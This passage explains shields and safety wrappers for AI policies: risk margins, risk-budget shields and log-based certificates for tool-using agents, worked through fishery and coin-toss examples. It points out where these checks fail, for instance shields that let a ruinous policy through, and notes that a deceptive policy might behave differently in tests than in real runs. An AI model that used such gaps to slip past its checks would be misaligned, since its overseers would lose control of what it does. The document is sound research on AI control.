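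It remains to find an α that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Berdoz and Wattenhofer do this one step of foresight at a time. The error with h steps to look ahead is at most the new error made at that step, plus γ times the error with h − 1 steps. Each new error comes from the world model, the choice of assessors or the choice of sampled futures. The sampling errors have only probabilistic limits, and the calculation involves a huge number of samples, so the proof gives each limit a tiny share of δ. The sum of all the errors is

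α = 2ΔU d′/(1 − γ)² + (√L/(1 − γ)) × (A + B) + γ^H ΔU/(1 − γ)

L = ln( 12(C|𝒜|)^(H−1) / δ )

A = √( (N − n)/(nNΓ) )

B = √( ΔU²/(2K) ) + γ √( ΔU²/(2C(1 − γ)²) )

Here |𝒜| is the number of actions, and N is the size of the population. Γ depends on the welfare function, and for the ordinary mean it is 1/ΔU².

**Model error.** The term 2ΔU d′/(1 − γ)² bounds the effect of the model's errors on an action value. More samples do not reduce it, because they all come from the same faulty model. The term is twice as large as necessary because the proof of the bound on wrong forecasts measures a quantity from the bottom of its range instead of the middle.

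The term with A accounts for the difference between the sampled assessors' welfare and the whole population's. It is zero if everyone answers. For welfare functions other than the ordinary mean, Γ can be very small, which makes the term large.

The term with B accounts for the random error that comes from sampling possible next states. Halving this term takes four times as many samples. C matters more than K when γ is above 0.5, because C is used to estimate the welfare of all later years rather than of one.

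**Finite horizon.** The last term, γ^H ΔU/(1 − γ), is meant to cover welfare more than H steps ahead, which the estimate leaves out. It is too small when U_min is above zero, because the missing welfare can then be as high as γ^H U_max/(1 − γ). The safety theorem does not need this term, because utilities are never negative and leaving out later steps can only make an estimate too low. A low estimate cannot admit an unsafe action, though it may block a safe one.

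The proof limits the chance of a wrong estimate to δ for one action in one state. With three actions available, the chance that at least one unsafe action is approved could be as high as 3δ. This matters if the policy is hostile, because it would pick exactly that action. An authority can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of actions, and the example below shows that the correction has little downside.

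### The margin in numbers

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, welfare is their ordinary mean, and γ is 0.5. The highest possible discounted total is then 2. Let ω be 0.5, the discounted total of a society whose welfare is always 0.25. The model's divergence is at most 0.001, about that of a model that gives a fair coin a 52.2% chance of heads. The wrapper chooses among three actions, looks four steps ahead and draws 10,000 samples for both K and C. Everyone in the population answers, and δ is 0.01.

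With these figures, d′ is √0.0005, or 0.0224. L is ln(12 × 30,000³ / 0.01), or 38.0, and its square root is 6.17.

| Part of α | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | 2 × 0.0224 / 0.25 | 0.179 |
| Sampled assessors | everyone answers | 0 |
| Sampled futures | (6.17 / 0.5) × (0.00707 + 0.00707) | 0.174 |
| Finite horizon | 0.0625 / 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Total | | 0.478 |

An action passes if its estimate is at least 0.25 + 1 + 0.478, or about 1.73. The largest possible estimate over four steps is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or 1.875, so an action's estimate has to reach 92% of the maximum. An action that keeps a society's welfare constant would pass only if that welfare were at least 0.92, although ω corresponds to a constant welfare of only 0.25.

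Checking the three actions takes about (3 × 10,000)⁴ calls to the world model, or 8 × 10¹⁷. A computer that made a billion calls per second would need about 26 years for one decision. Berdoz and Wattenhofer also count human feedback, which they compare to ballots, among the resources the method needs. Unless the sampled states often repeat, every citizen in this example would have to judge hundreds of quadrillions of imaginary societies. In practice, a statistical model of people's preferences would have to predict their judgments, and α does not account for that model's errors.

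The next table changes one setting at a time. No action can pass if the threshold is above 1.875.

| Change | α | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 1.728 |
| δ of one in a million | 0.498 | 1.748 |
| δ of one in a billion | 0.512 | 1.762 |
| Divergence of 0.0001 | 0.356 | 1.606 |
| Divergence of 0.01 | 0.865 | 2.115 |
| 1,000 samples for both K and C | 0.803 | 2.053 |
| 10,000 assessors from a population of a million | 0.601 | 1.851 |
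| 1,000 assessors from a population of a million | 0.868 | 2.118 |

Making δ ten million times smaller raises α by only 0.034, because δ appears inside a logarithm that is itself under a square root. Model error has a much larger effect. Making the divergence d ten times larger multiplies its part of α by more than three, and the wrapper then blocks everything. The limit in this example is a divergence of about 0.0033, which corresponds to a model that gives a fair coin a 54% chance of heads. A very small δ is therefore no sign of a good wrapper. The size of d matters more, though whether anyone can know it is a separate problem.

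Using fewer samples or assessors does not work either. With 1,000 samples instead of 10,000, the calculation takes less than a day instead of 26 years, but no action can pass. The sample is too small because the sampling limits have to hold throughout the whole tree of imagined futures, whereas 1,000 people would be ample for an opinion poll about one state of society.

The example also makes the problem easier by setting γ to 0.5. That is too low for planning a pension system, because welfare ten years away counts for about a thousandth as much as welfare today. At γ = 0.9, with utilities between 0 and 1 and ω at half the highest total, the safety test can tolerate a much less accurate model than near-optimality can. With unlimited samples and foresight, it could still admit some actions at a divergence of almost 0.001, around 8,000 times the limit for a near-optimal policy with a tolerance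 of 10%. But the wrapper would have to look at least 15 steps ahead before any action could pass. With three actions and δ at 0.01, that would take more than 10⁷⁰ calls to the model for each decision, which is impossible.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer report no experiments, so these figures come from the formula, not from a working system. A wrapper with a smaller margin might make few mistakes in practice, but their theorem would not cover it.

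### The price of a short-term sacrifice

The heavy computation comes from sampling, which a small problem like the fishery does not need. With only three states, a wrapper can calculate the action values exactly. If its world model is also perfect, α is zero and the threshold is γω + U_max. With ω at 50 and a highest possible catch of 10, the threshold is 45 + 10 = 55.

All three quotas pass when the stock is healthy, as they should. When the stock is depleted, the closed season fails with an action value of 52.2, even though it is the best action available and is safe by the definition, with an expected attainable welfare of 58.0. The wrapper blocks it because a closed season brings in no fish this year, which lowers the action value used in the test. The definition ignores the missing catch because it replaces the actual immediate reward with the highest possible one.

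The same thing happens in the worked example, where later years can contribute at most 0.875 to an estimate, so an action cannot pass unless its estimated immediate welfare is at least 0.85. This rules out any decision that substantially reduces welfare at the start, such as a tax rise to pay for flood defences, no matter how much good it does later.

The wrapper could easily reduce this problem because it has already estimated the immediate welfare, r̂. It could subtract r̂ from Q̂ and require only that the remainder reach γω plus a margin. In the fishery, the closed season would score 52.2 against a requirement of 45 and pass. The small and large quotas would score 44.6 and 23.5 and fail, so the test would match the definition in every case.

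In the worked example, removing the unnecessary horizon term and keeping the same limits on model and sampling error gives a margin of about 0.24. Later welfare would then have to reach 0.49 out of a possible 0.875, and a society with constant welfare could pass at 0.56 instead of 0.92. Much of the strictness of Berdoz and Wattenhofer's wrapper therefore comes from a shortcut in the proof. A test without the horizon term, which they do not consider, could remove that strictness without a better model. About half of the smaller margin is still model error, which no change to the test would eliminate.

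## Limiting the risk of a whole run

Even with a perfect model, a wrapper that checks each decision separately does not account for the risk from earlier decisions. In the fishery, setting a large quota when the stock is healthy and closing the season after a depletion both count as safe at ω = 50, but a policy that does only these two things is certain to destroy the stock eventually.

Research on shields therefore bounds a different quantity, the probability that a run ever enters a bad state. Heck and colleagues write ν (nu) for this limit, the run's risk budget. To stay within the budget, a wrapper has to calculate how much risk each action adds. Let V_min(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from state s under any policy, and let Q_min(s, a) be the same probability when the first action is a and the safest possible policy chooses the rest. The action adds a risk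 of Q_min(s, a) − V_min(s).

In the fishery, V_min is zero for a healthy stock, because a permanent closure keeps it healthy. A depleted stock has a 1% chance of collapsing in each closed season and a 50% chance of staying depleted for another year. Its V_min, v, therefore satisfies v = 0.01 + 0.5v, which gives v = 0.02, or 2%.

| Stock | Quota | Lowest possible chance of ever collapsing | Added risk |
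|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy | small | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Healthy | large | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Depleted | none | 2% | 0 |
| Depleted | small | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| Depleted | large | 51% | 49% |

Suppose the risk budget for the whole future is 5%. A wrapper could admit a large quota in eight healthy seasons and only closed seasons otherwise. The chance of collapse is then at most 1 − 0.994⁸, or 4.7%, whatever the policy does. If the wrapper admits only small quotas, it can allow 51 seasons of fishing, for a total catch of 204 instead of 80. Either way, it needs a memory to count past seasons.

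Both wrappers eventually close the fishery for good. The limit requires this, because taking the same risk every year forever makes ruin certain. An authority that finds this too strict can instead limit the risk over a fixed period, such as a hundred years, and include the current year in the state.

### When no risk is acceptable

A wrapper needs no memory when the budget is zero. Alshiekh and colleagues' classical shields allow only riskless actions, and Heck and colleagues credit them with two strong guarantees. The shields are safe, meaning that any wrapped policy stays within the limit, and permissive, meaning that they don't change a policy that stays within the limit unaided.

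Both guarantees hold because, when the allowed probability of failure is zero, there is no risk to divide between parts of a run. If the shield blocks an action, that action has some chance of leading to a state from which even the safest policy might fail. Any policy that takes it exceeds the limit, so blocking it does not interfere with a safe policy. If the shield admits an action, every possible next state still offers a way to continue without risk, so the shield can apply the same test there, and its decision depends only on the current state.

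When every action carries some risk, as with a depleted fish stock, Heck and colleagues extend the classical shield to allow the actions with the lowest risk, which here means the closed season. When one of their other shields blocks a choice, it restricts the policy to these same actions and rescales the policy's probabilities.

### Tolerating a little more than the minimum

Jansen and colleagues' probabilistic shields, in the version published in 2020, admit some actions that are riskier than the safest one. Heck and colleagues call them δ-shields. For a factor δ between 0 and 1, the shield admits an action if

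δ × Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

When the factor δ is 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one available. Raising δ makes the shield stricter. This δ is not a probability and is unrelated to the δ in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition.

Heck and colleagues illustrate the problem with a run of three stages. At each of the first two, the policy chooses between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The third stage has an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster. A policy that takes one risky action has a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, and taking both raises the total to 27.1%.

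If the limit is 20%, a run can include one risky action but not two. At both stages, the risky action has a Q_min of 19% and the safest action has 10%, a ratio of 1.9. A shield with a factor of 0.5 therefore admits the risky action both times, and the run exceeds the limit. A shield with a factor of 0.6 blocks it both times, although the limit allows it once. No factor admits it only once, because the shield applies the same test to the same numbers at both stages.

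The shield also compares each action with the safest alternative instead of with the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the factor is 0.5. If the safest action has a risk of 10% and another has 14%, the shield admits the second, even though that action alone breaks the limit. If the safest action has no risk and the only other action has 10%, no policy can break the limit, but the shield still blocks the second action. In the fishery, it would block every quota from a healthy stock, however small the factor, because any multiple of the safest action's zero risk is zero.

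In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) also warn that Jansen and colleagues' approach can violate safety in practice. Memoryless shields remain in use because they are easier to compute. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) allow an action if some policy could then stay safe for h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, they allow those whose probability of staying safe is within κ of the highest. They acknowledge that the shield ignores accumulated risk and that a run may reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds. In exchange, the shield can start without the transition probabilities and estimate them while the policy learns.

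### Why no wrapper can be both safe and permissive

A wrapper with memory can solve the three-stage example by blocking the second risky action if the policy has already taken the first, but memory is not enough when a run can branch at random. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state process in which no shield has both strong guarantees.

The proof for a limit of 50% comes down to an example with a fair coin toss. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the policy then chooses between a harmless action and one that always leads to the bad state.

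| Policy | After heads | After tails | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ruinous | harmless | 50% |
| B | harmless | ruinous | 50% |
| C | ruinous | ruinous | 100% |

A permissive shield must not change A or B, which are within the limit, but a safe shield must change C, which exceeds it. Suppose the coin lands heads and the policy proposes the ruinous action. The policy could be A or C, because both have behaved identically so far. If the shield blocks the action, it changes A. If it allows the action, C has used the whole budget, so the shield must block C's ruinous action after tails. But after tails, C has behaved exactly like B, so the shield blocks B as well. Either way, the shield changes a safe policy, and it would still do so if it reduced the probability of the ruinous action instead of blocking it.

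The argument also works for other limits if we add outcomes that the policy can't influence. For a limit of 10%, suppose the run fails immediately 5% of the time, reaches the coin toss 10% of the time and ends safely otherwise. The total risk is at most 10% exactly when the risk among runs that reach the toss is at most 50%.

The theorem already assumes a perfect world model and unlimited computing power, so a better model or more computing power cannot overcome it. The shield has no information about what the policy would have done if the coin had landed the other way. An authority with a frozen copy of the policy could test it on both outcomes before the toss, which would distinguish A from C. But this requires exploring every branch, and a policy with hidden aims might behave differently if it can tell a test from a real run. Heck and colleagues' shields use only the history of the actual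 run.

### Two ways to keep a tally

Since no shield can have both strong guarantees in every process, one option is to keep one and weaken the other. Heck and colleagues propose two shields that do this. Both use the full history h, which consists of the states s₀, s₁, … and the policy's choices d₁, d₂, …. Each choice assigns a probability to every action. If a black box reveals only the action it chose, an authority would have to estimate these probabilities by querying the policy repeatedly.

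The optimistic shield adds up the incurred risk:

irisk(h, d) = Σ Pr(h_k) × ( Q_min(s_k, d_{k+1}) − V_min(s_k) ), summed over the steps k so far

The last choice in the sum is d, the one under review. Pr(h_k) is the probability of the path the run took up to step k. The shield admits d if the sum is at most ν − V_min(s₀), the part of the budget left after unavoidable risk.

The pessimistic shield instead measures how much safer the policy has been than the most dangerous one possible. V_max and Q_max are defined like V_min and Q_min, but with the most dangerous policy in place of the safest. The incurred safety is

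isafety(h, d) = Σ Pr(h_k) × ( V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_{k+1}) ), summed over the same steps

The shield admits a choice only if this sum is at least V_max(s₀) − ν. Until then, it admits only the safest actions.

In the three-stage example with a limit of 20%, V_min is 0.1 and V_max is 0.271 at the start. Suppose the policy chooses the risky or the harmless action with equal probability at the first stage.

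| Shield | Calculation | Result | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 | 0.045 | at most 0.1 | admit |
| Pessimistic | 0.271 − (0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19) | 0.0405 | at least 0.071 | block |

The optimistic shield works well in this process. If the policy takes the first risky action with certainty, the tally is 0.09. The second risky action would add 0.9 × 0.09 and raise the tally to 0.171, so the shield blocks it.

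Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, and that the actions it allows on any one path are consistent with some safe policy. The second guarantee is weak because it covers each path separately. After the coin toss, the ruinous action adds 0.5 × 1 to the tally on either branch, which exactly equals the budget. The shield allows the action on both branches, so policy C passes unchanged and ruin is certain.

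The fishery, with a budget of 5%, has the same problem. Consider a policy that sets a large quota in every healthy year and closes the fishery in every depleted one. If the stock stays healthy, the path probabilities are 1, 0.7, 0.49 and so on, and the tally can never exceed 0.006 / 0.3, or 2%. Every other path gives a lower total. The shield therefore never intervenes, although this policy is certain to destroy the stock eventually. The shield even allows a large quota when the stock is depleted, if the first depletion follows at least six healthy years with large quotas. The path that reaches depletion after six such years has a probability of only 5%, so a large quota with a 50% chance of immediate collapse raises the tally to 4.2%.

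The pessimistic shield is always safe, and it blocks a choice only when some unsafe policy would have behaved the same way so far. In the fishery, a reckless policy can eventually destroy the stock from any state before collapse, so V_max is always 1 and even a cautious policy gains no incurred safety. The shield therefore permits no fishing at all, even under a safe policy. With the same model and budget, the other shield allows a policy that is certain to cause collapse.

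### Dividing the budget in advance

In the coin example, a wrapper can be safe without blocking both ruinous actions. It could allow the ruinous action with probability up to p after heads and up to 1 − p after tails. The worst allowed policy then has a risk of 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 50% for every p. Heck and colleagues call such a wrapper a saturated shield, meaning that it is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy.

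At p = 1, the wrapper leaves policy A unchanged but changes B, and at p = 0 it leaves B unchanged but changes A. At p = 0.5, it changes both but allows gambles of up to 50% on each branch. None of these wrappers is more permissive than the others, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one, and someone has to decide where to allow the acceptable risk. If the branches were good and bad harvests in a society, for example, the decision would be whether the government may gamble after a good harvest or after a bad one.

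Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but their general proof depends on the axiom of choice and gives no way to compute one. For processes in which no state can recur, a linear program can compute one. They also show that the optimistic shield allows everything that at least one saturated shield allows. Each saturated shield is safe, but the combination may not be, because it uses the same risk budget several times.

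A more practical method starts from a list of past situations and the policy's choices in them, such as a log file. The initial shield admits only the safest actions. The method then takes the entries one at a time, adds each to the set of admitted choices and calculates the highest risk that any policy could now reach:

V(h) = max{ V_min(last state of h), Q(h, d) for every choice d admitted after h }

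Here Q(h, d) is the average of V over the histories that could follow. If the result at the start of the run is above ν, the method removes the entry again. In the coin example, suppose the log first records the ruinous action after heads. Adding it gives a worst case of 50%, so the method keeps it. Adding the ruinous action after tails would then raise the worst case to 100%, so the method removes it. If the log had listed the two actions in the opposite order, the method would have kept the one after tails and removed the one after heads.

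The log affects only how permissive the shield is. Safety comes from the calculation, so even a misleading log can't make the shield unsafe if the model is correct. This differs from certificates that estimate the risk itself from logs. As the log grows, the shield approaches a saturated one, though it may never reach saturation in finite time. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, shields built this way were usually the most permissive of the safe ones. But each entry covers only one exact history, and in a society no history repeats exactly. A memoryless version applies each entry wherever the same state occurs, which makes smaller logs more useful but often makes the shield more restrictive.

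### Why the shield must not change during a run

The same method can work without an existing log. The first run allows only the safest actions. Afterwards, the method reviews every action the policy proposed and adds those that fit within the budget to the allowed set, so the next run starts with a more permissive shield. A safe but unfamiliar action is therefore blocked the first time but may be allowed in the next run.

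Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield immediately can break the guarantee. Suppose the shield in the coin example starts with only the harmless actions, the coin lands heads, and policy C proposes the ruinous action. Adding that action gives a worst-case risk of 50%, so an immediate update admits it. If the coin had landed tails, the shield would have started from the same initial set and admitted the ruinous action there too. C is therefore ruined either way, even though each shield it used was safe by itself.

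Each shield's safety calculation covers both branches and is valid only if the same shield applies to both. The division of the budget between the branches must be fixed before the outcome of the toss is known, because updating the shield afterward would give the whole budget to whichever branch occurs.

This restriction matters most for a society, which has only one run. It can't wait until the next run to try a new policy, so it would have to build the shield beforehand, perhaps from simulated runs in its world model. A deceptive policy might behave differently in the simulation, which could make the shield less useful but not less safe.

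### Policies that declare how they will spend their budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall let the policy divide the budget itself. Each state carries a number q, the risk that the run may still take, which starts at the limit. When the policy chooses its action probabilities π(a), it must also declare a budget b(s′) for every possible next state. The shield enforces two conditions:

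Σ π(a) P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ q, summed over actions and next states

b(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every next state

β(s′) is a computed upper bound on V_min(s′), and for a bad state it is 1. When the run reaches s′, the declared b(s′) becomes the new q.

The first condition ensures that the average budget never rises. If a run reaches a bad state with probability x, its average budget is then at least x, because a bad state requires a budget of 1. This average can't exceed the starting budget, so x can't exceed the limit. The second condition ensures that every next state has enough budget for at least the safest way to continue, so the policy can keep to the budgets it declares.

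β has to be an upper bound because the usual approximation errs on the dangerous side. Value iteration, the standard method for computing V_min, starts at zero for all states that are not bad and works upwards. For the depleted fish stock it gives 1%, 1.5%, 1.75% and so on, approaching the true 2% from below. If a designer stopped at 1%, the policy could declare a budget that no behaviour could keep. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, a method that also approaches the value from above.

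Suppose the fishery starts with a healthy stock and a budget of 5%, and the policy proposes a large quota, which has a 30% chance of depleting the stock. If the policy declares the minimum of 2% for a depleted stock, it can declare 6.3% for a healthy one, because 0.7 × 6.3% + 0.3 × 2% is about 5%. It can also declare zero for a healthy stock and 16.7% for a depleted one. It could then set a small quota after a depletion, which requires a budget of 11.4%, but it could not fish again if the stock stayed healthy.

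The 2025 paper proves that, if β is exact, the best policy under this shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy without it. In the abstract of *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues make the stronger claim that every safe policy is admissible. This seems to contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem that no safe shield leaves every safe policy unchanged.

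The two results are compatible because the shields receive different information. In the coin example, policy A can declare a budget of 1 after heads and 0 after tails, and B can declare the reverse. Both declarations average 0.5, so both policies can proceed. C would need a budget of 1 on each branch, which exceeds the limit. The declarations let the shield distinguish A from C before the toss, which a shield that receives only states and actions cannot do. If the designer fixed the budgets at p and 1 − p, the policies could not declare their own, and the result would be the saturated shields described above.

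The formal claim in the 2026 paper is also weaker than its abstract. The claim is that for every safe policy, some policy complies with the shield and earns at most ε less, so the shield may still change the original policy. The loss depends on how closely β matches the true minimum. In the fishery, with a limit of 5%, a γ of 0.9 and a largest catch of 10, the paper's formula allows a loss of up to 4 if β is 0.1 percentage points too high, compared with an unrestricted optimum of 65.1.

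This is a serious limitation for a finished black-box policy, which declares no budgets. The 2025 experiments trained policies under the shield from the start. An authority could ask a language model to state its budgets before each decision. It would not have to trust the answer, because the shield enforces whatever budgets the model declares. A poor or dishonest declaration would waste budget but not raise the risk above the limit. However, the declaration has to cover every possible next state, which is easy for three levels of fish stock but very hard for a national economy.

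The training experiments covered small games and control tasks, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest was a version of Pacman that had more than 100,000 states even after the researchers removed the coins, which affect the reward but not the danger. The shielded policies stayed within the limits throughout training and earned higher rewards than policies trained with two standard methods that build the limit into learning. They learned more slowly than an unshielded policy, especially in a task where the shortest route crossed lava.

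### When the probabilities are uncertain

The 2025 shield requires the exact transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety. The 2026 version replaces each probability with a range and applies the budget condition to the worst values within the ranges. If every true probability lies in its range, the limit also holds in the real process. The researchers computed the ranges from samples so that this condition is met with 95% confidence. They call this confidence level δ, a third meaning of the letter.

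Small samples make the ranges very wide. In the fishery example, the records of twenty closed seasons show no collapse. Three states, three quotas and three next states give up to 27 transitions to estimate. At 95% confidence for all of them together, the paper's method puts the chance of collapse in such a closed season between 0 and 29.5%, although the true value is 1%. Even if a large quota were known to deplete a healthy stock exactly 30% of the time, the wrapper would have to assign that quota a risk of at least 8.9%, so a budget of 5% would not allow it.

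Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. In one version of Pacman, the smaller samples left the ranges so wide that they could not build a shield for the required limit. With more samples, rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. Shields built by treating the observed frequencies as exact often earned more, but frequently exceeded the limit when samples were small or moderate.

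The new shields satisfied the limit in these tests, but the researchers measured safety over 15 runs, which is too few to assess small risks reliably. A policy with a 5% risk of an accident per run would complete all 15 runs without one 46% of the time. The theorem is therefore much stronger evidence than the tests, provided that its assumptions hold.

One of those assumptions is that the method has either a complete list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for each one, because no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. If the minimum is 1%, a large enough sample is unlikely to miss a possible transition. A hazard with a probability of one in a thousand would fall below that minimum, and the shield could leave it out.

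## Certifying a filter from logged behaviour

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built their robust shields from a fixed number of simulated outcomes for each combination of state and action. An agent that works on a computer produces similar data anyway, because its software logs every state, action and outcome. Baheri and Wei use such logs to bound the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm during a task of at most T tool calls. Their guarantee applies to the interface between the agent and its tools, because developers replace the language model inside an agent within months and a proof about one model soon becomes obsolete.

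### Turning a transcript into a state

A language model chooses each tool call from the whole transcript, which contains every prompt, call and reply so far. Nobody could estimate probabilities for every possible transcript, so engineers reduce each transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates. Baheri and Wei's file-system sandbox uses four: whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write there, has confirmation for the change, and has already issued a destructive call. These give 16 states, and the agent has six actions (read, change permissions, write, delete, send and HALT), so there are 96 combinations of state and action.

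The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Once the current state and action are known, the rest of the transcript does not affect the probabilities of the next state.
- Harm is permanent, so a run that enters an unsafe state stays there.
- HALT is available in every other state and ends the run safely.
- The outcome of an action does not depend on which policy chose it.

The last assumption allows one certificate to cover many models. It holds for a delete command only if the action or the predicates record everything relevant about the command, such as the file's path. This is hard for some actions. If "send" covers every possible email, a more persuasive model may get different replies from the same action, and a few predicates could hardly record how persuasive an email is.

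The predicates also have to be correct. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies which rules a gate on tool calls can enforce, and gives the example of an assistant that must never email personal data to an unapproved recipient. Software can check the recipient against a list, but only a fallible classifier can judge whether the message contains personal data. Baheri and Wei's certificate has no term for such misjudgements. A gate that acts before each call also cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because a missing confirmation could always still come later.

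### What a log can establish

The next step is to estimate, for each state and action, how likely each next state is. This is difficult because the agent's own behaviour determines how often each combination appears in the log. If an agent tries a command that fails half the time, repeats it until it works once and never uses it again, the share of successes in its log is 69% on average instead of 50%, because the agent stops just after a success.

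Baheri and Wei avoid this bias by fixing a number n₀ for each combination before they see any data, then using only the first n₀ outcomes. If the log contains fewer than n₀, they treat the probabilities as completely unknown. If n₀ were 1, they would use only the first attempt in the example's log, which succeeds half the time.

An organisation that has already examined its logs cannot choose n₀ this way. Baheri and Wei recommend that it use data held back for the purpose, or a statistical method that remains valid whatever the sample size turns out to be. The logs supply the probabilities, but engineers must still list the possible next states for each combination. Listing extra states only loosens the bound, but omitting a possible one invalidates the guarantee.

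The logged frequencies will differ somewhat from the true probabilities. If we add up the absolute differences over all the possible next states, the total is at most

radius = √( (2/n₀) × ln( (2^k − 2) R / δ ) )

where k is the number of possible next states and R is the number of combinations. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every combination that has enough data. If only one next state is possible, there is nothing to estimate and the radius is zero.

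Suppose there are 200 combinations, δ is 5%, and an action can turn out either harmless or harmful. The logarithm is then ln(2 × 200 / 0.05), or 8.99, and 1,000 logged outcomes give a radius of 0.134. The harmless outcome must lose whatever probability the harmful one gains, so at most half the radius can move from one to the other. Even if none of the 1,000 logged calls did harm, the certificate must allow for a 6.7% chance that the next one does.

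| Logged outcomes, none harmful | Radius | Highest plausible chance of harm per call | The same from an exact binomial interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.424 | 21% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.134 | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 2.1% | 0.09% |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.67% | 0.009% |

The last column uses Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' type of interval, at the same confidence level. With ten times as much data, its upper limit for an event that has never occurred shrinks about tenfold, while Baheri and Wei's shrinks only about threefold. Their formula is therefore weakest for rare harms, which matter most here. However, its proof doesn't require every logged outcome to have the same distribution, which helps when the predicates miss something relevant.

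### The worst policy and the worst plausible probabilities

The certificate comes from a calculation that works backwards from the end of the task. Let V̄_k(s) be the bound on the chance of harm when k calls remain. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. In every other state it is 0 when no calls remain, and otherwise

V̄_k(s) = max over admitted actions a of [ max over plausible probabilities q of Σ q(s′) V̄_{k−1}(s′) ]

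The outer maximum assumes the policy chooses the most dangerous admitted action, and the inner one assumes the most dangerous probabilities consistent with the logs. The calculation finds these probabilities by starting with the logged frequencies and moving probability, up to half the radius in total, from the safest next states to the riskiest.

Suppose the wrapper admits the action from the table throughout a task of ten calls, and the log contains 10,000 harmless outcomes. The bound on the risk is 2.1% with one call left. With two left, it is 2.1% plus 97.9% of 2.1%, or 4.2%, and with ten left it is 19%. A risk budget of 5% would therefore rule out using the action on every call, even though it did no harm in 10,000 logged calls. Meeting that budget would take about 172,000 harmless outcomes. With the exact interval, 10,000 outcomes would be enough, because the bound over ten calls would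 be below 1%.

If there is too little data on a combination that could cause harm, the calculation treats harm as certain. The logs therefore have to cover normal operation but need not contain any accidents. In the sandbox, one wrapper instead treated the logged frequencies as exact. It certified zero risk and let an adversarial policy do harm every time.

Baheri and Wei's Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs,

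V_k^π(s) ≤ V_k*(s) ≤ V̄_k(s)

for every state s, every k up to T and every policy π that takes only admitted actions. V_k^π(s) is the true chance that policy π causes harm within k more calls, and V_k*(s) is the highest such chance for any policy behind the wrapper. If V̄_T is at most the risk budget ε in the starting state, no policy behind the wrapper has more than an ε chance of causing harm during the task.

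The first inequality lets one certificate cover every model. Choosing at random can't raise the risk above that of the worst single choice, because a random policy's risk is the average over its choices. Using the whole transcript can't raise it either, because under the first assumption the transcript adds no information about what will happen next. The second inequality holds whenever the true probabilities are among the plausible ones, which fails with probability at most δ.

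The proof also covers what happens after the wrapper blocks a call. If the wrapper asks the model again, the model and the retry procedure together count as one policy, which still takes only admitted actions. An operator can therefore replace the model without redoing the calculation. In a later experiment, the same wrapper kept six language-model agents and one scripted agent from causing any harm.

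Baheri and Wei's contribution is to obtain the bound from logs in which the agent's own behaviour determined what was recorded. They do not claim that covering every policy is new, since any shield does so by construction. They state that the bound holds only while the definition of harm, the environment, the interface, the permissions and the predicates stay the same, so a new tool or a wider permission requires a new certificate even if the model has not changed.

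### Choosing which actions to forbid

A wrapper that admits only HALT has zero risk, so it always passes the test. To find a more useful one, Baheri and Wei start by admitting everything and then forbid one action in one state at a time until the bound is within the budget. At each step, they consider the states that the worst policy would visit and the most dangerous admitted action in each.

The quickest way to lower the risk is often to trap the agent at its starting point. To prevent this, the search divides each reduction in risk by a penalty based on how often a reference policy uses the action when it pursues the task. Suppose removing one action lowers the bound by 0.10, but the reference policy often uses it, so its penalty is 0.51. Removing another lowers the bound by only 0.05, but the reference policy never uses it, so its penalty is 0.01. The ratios are about 0.2 and 5, so the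 search removes the second action first. If several removals would each meet the budget, the search chooses the one that leaves the most risk, since there is no reason to be safer than the budget requires. It also prioritizes removals that leave the goal reachable.

The search always ends, because in the worst case only HALT remains. Baheri and Wei do not claim that it finds the least restrictive wrapper. A poor reference policy can make the wrapper less useful, but the bound still holds. Heck and colleagues' method works in the opposite direction, starting with the safest possible shield and adding choices from a log. It needs the true probabilities from the outset.

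Engineers can choose a wrapper from the same logs they use to certify it, because the statistical claim concerns only the transition probabilities. If every radius is large enough, the bounds are correct for all possible wrappers at once. They therefore hold however the wrapper is chosen, even if engineers try many and pick one that fits the logs by luck. This argument doesn't extend to the predicates. If engineers change them after looking at the logs, they need fresh logs for the certificate.

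### Comparing the certificate with the true risk

Baheri and Wei tested the bound in a 7 × 7 grid where they knew the true probabilities. An agent has 16 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. The nine cells in the middle are unsafe, and each move slips with probability 0.16. Without a wrapper, the worst policy almost always ends up in an unsafe cell.

With a budget of 10% and logs of 12,000 runs, the search produced a wrapper with a certified risk of 7.2%. The exact risk under the worst admitted policy was 0.9%. In 40,000 simulated runs, that policy reached an unsafe cell 1.0% of the time. A competent policy and a random one each did so in 0.0% of runs.

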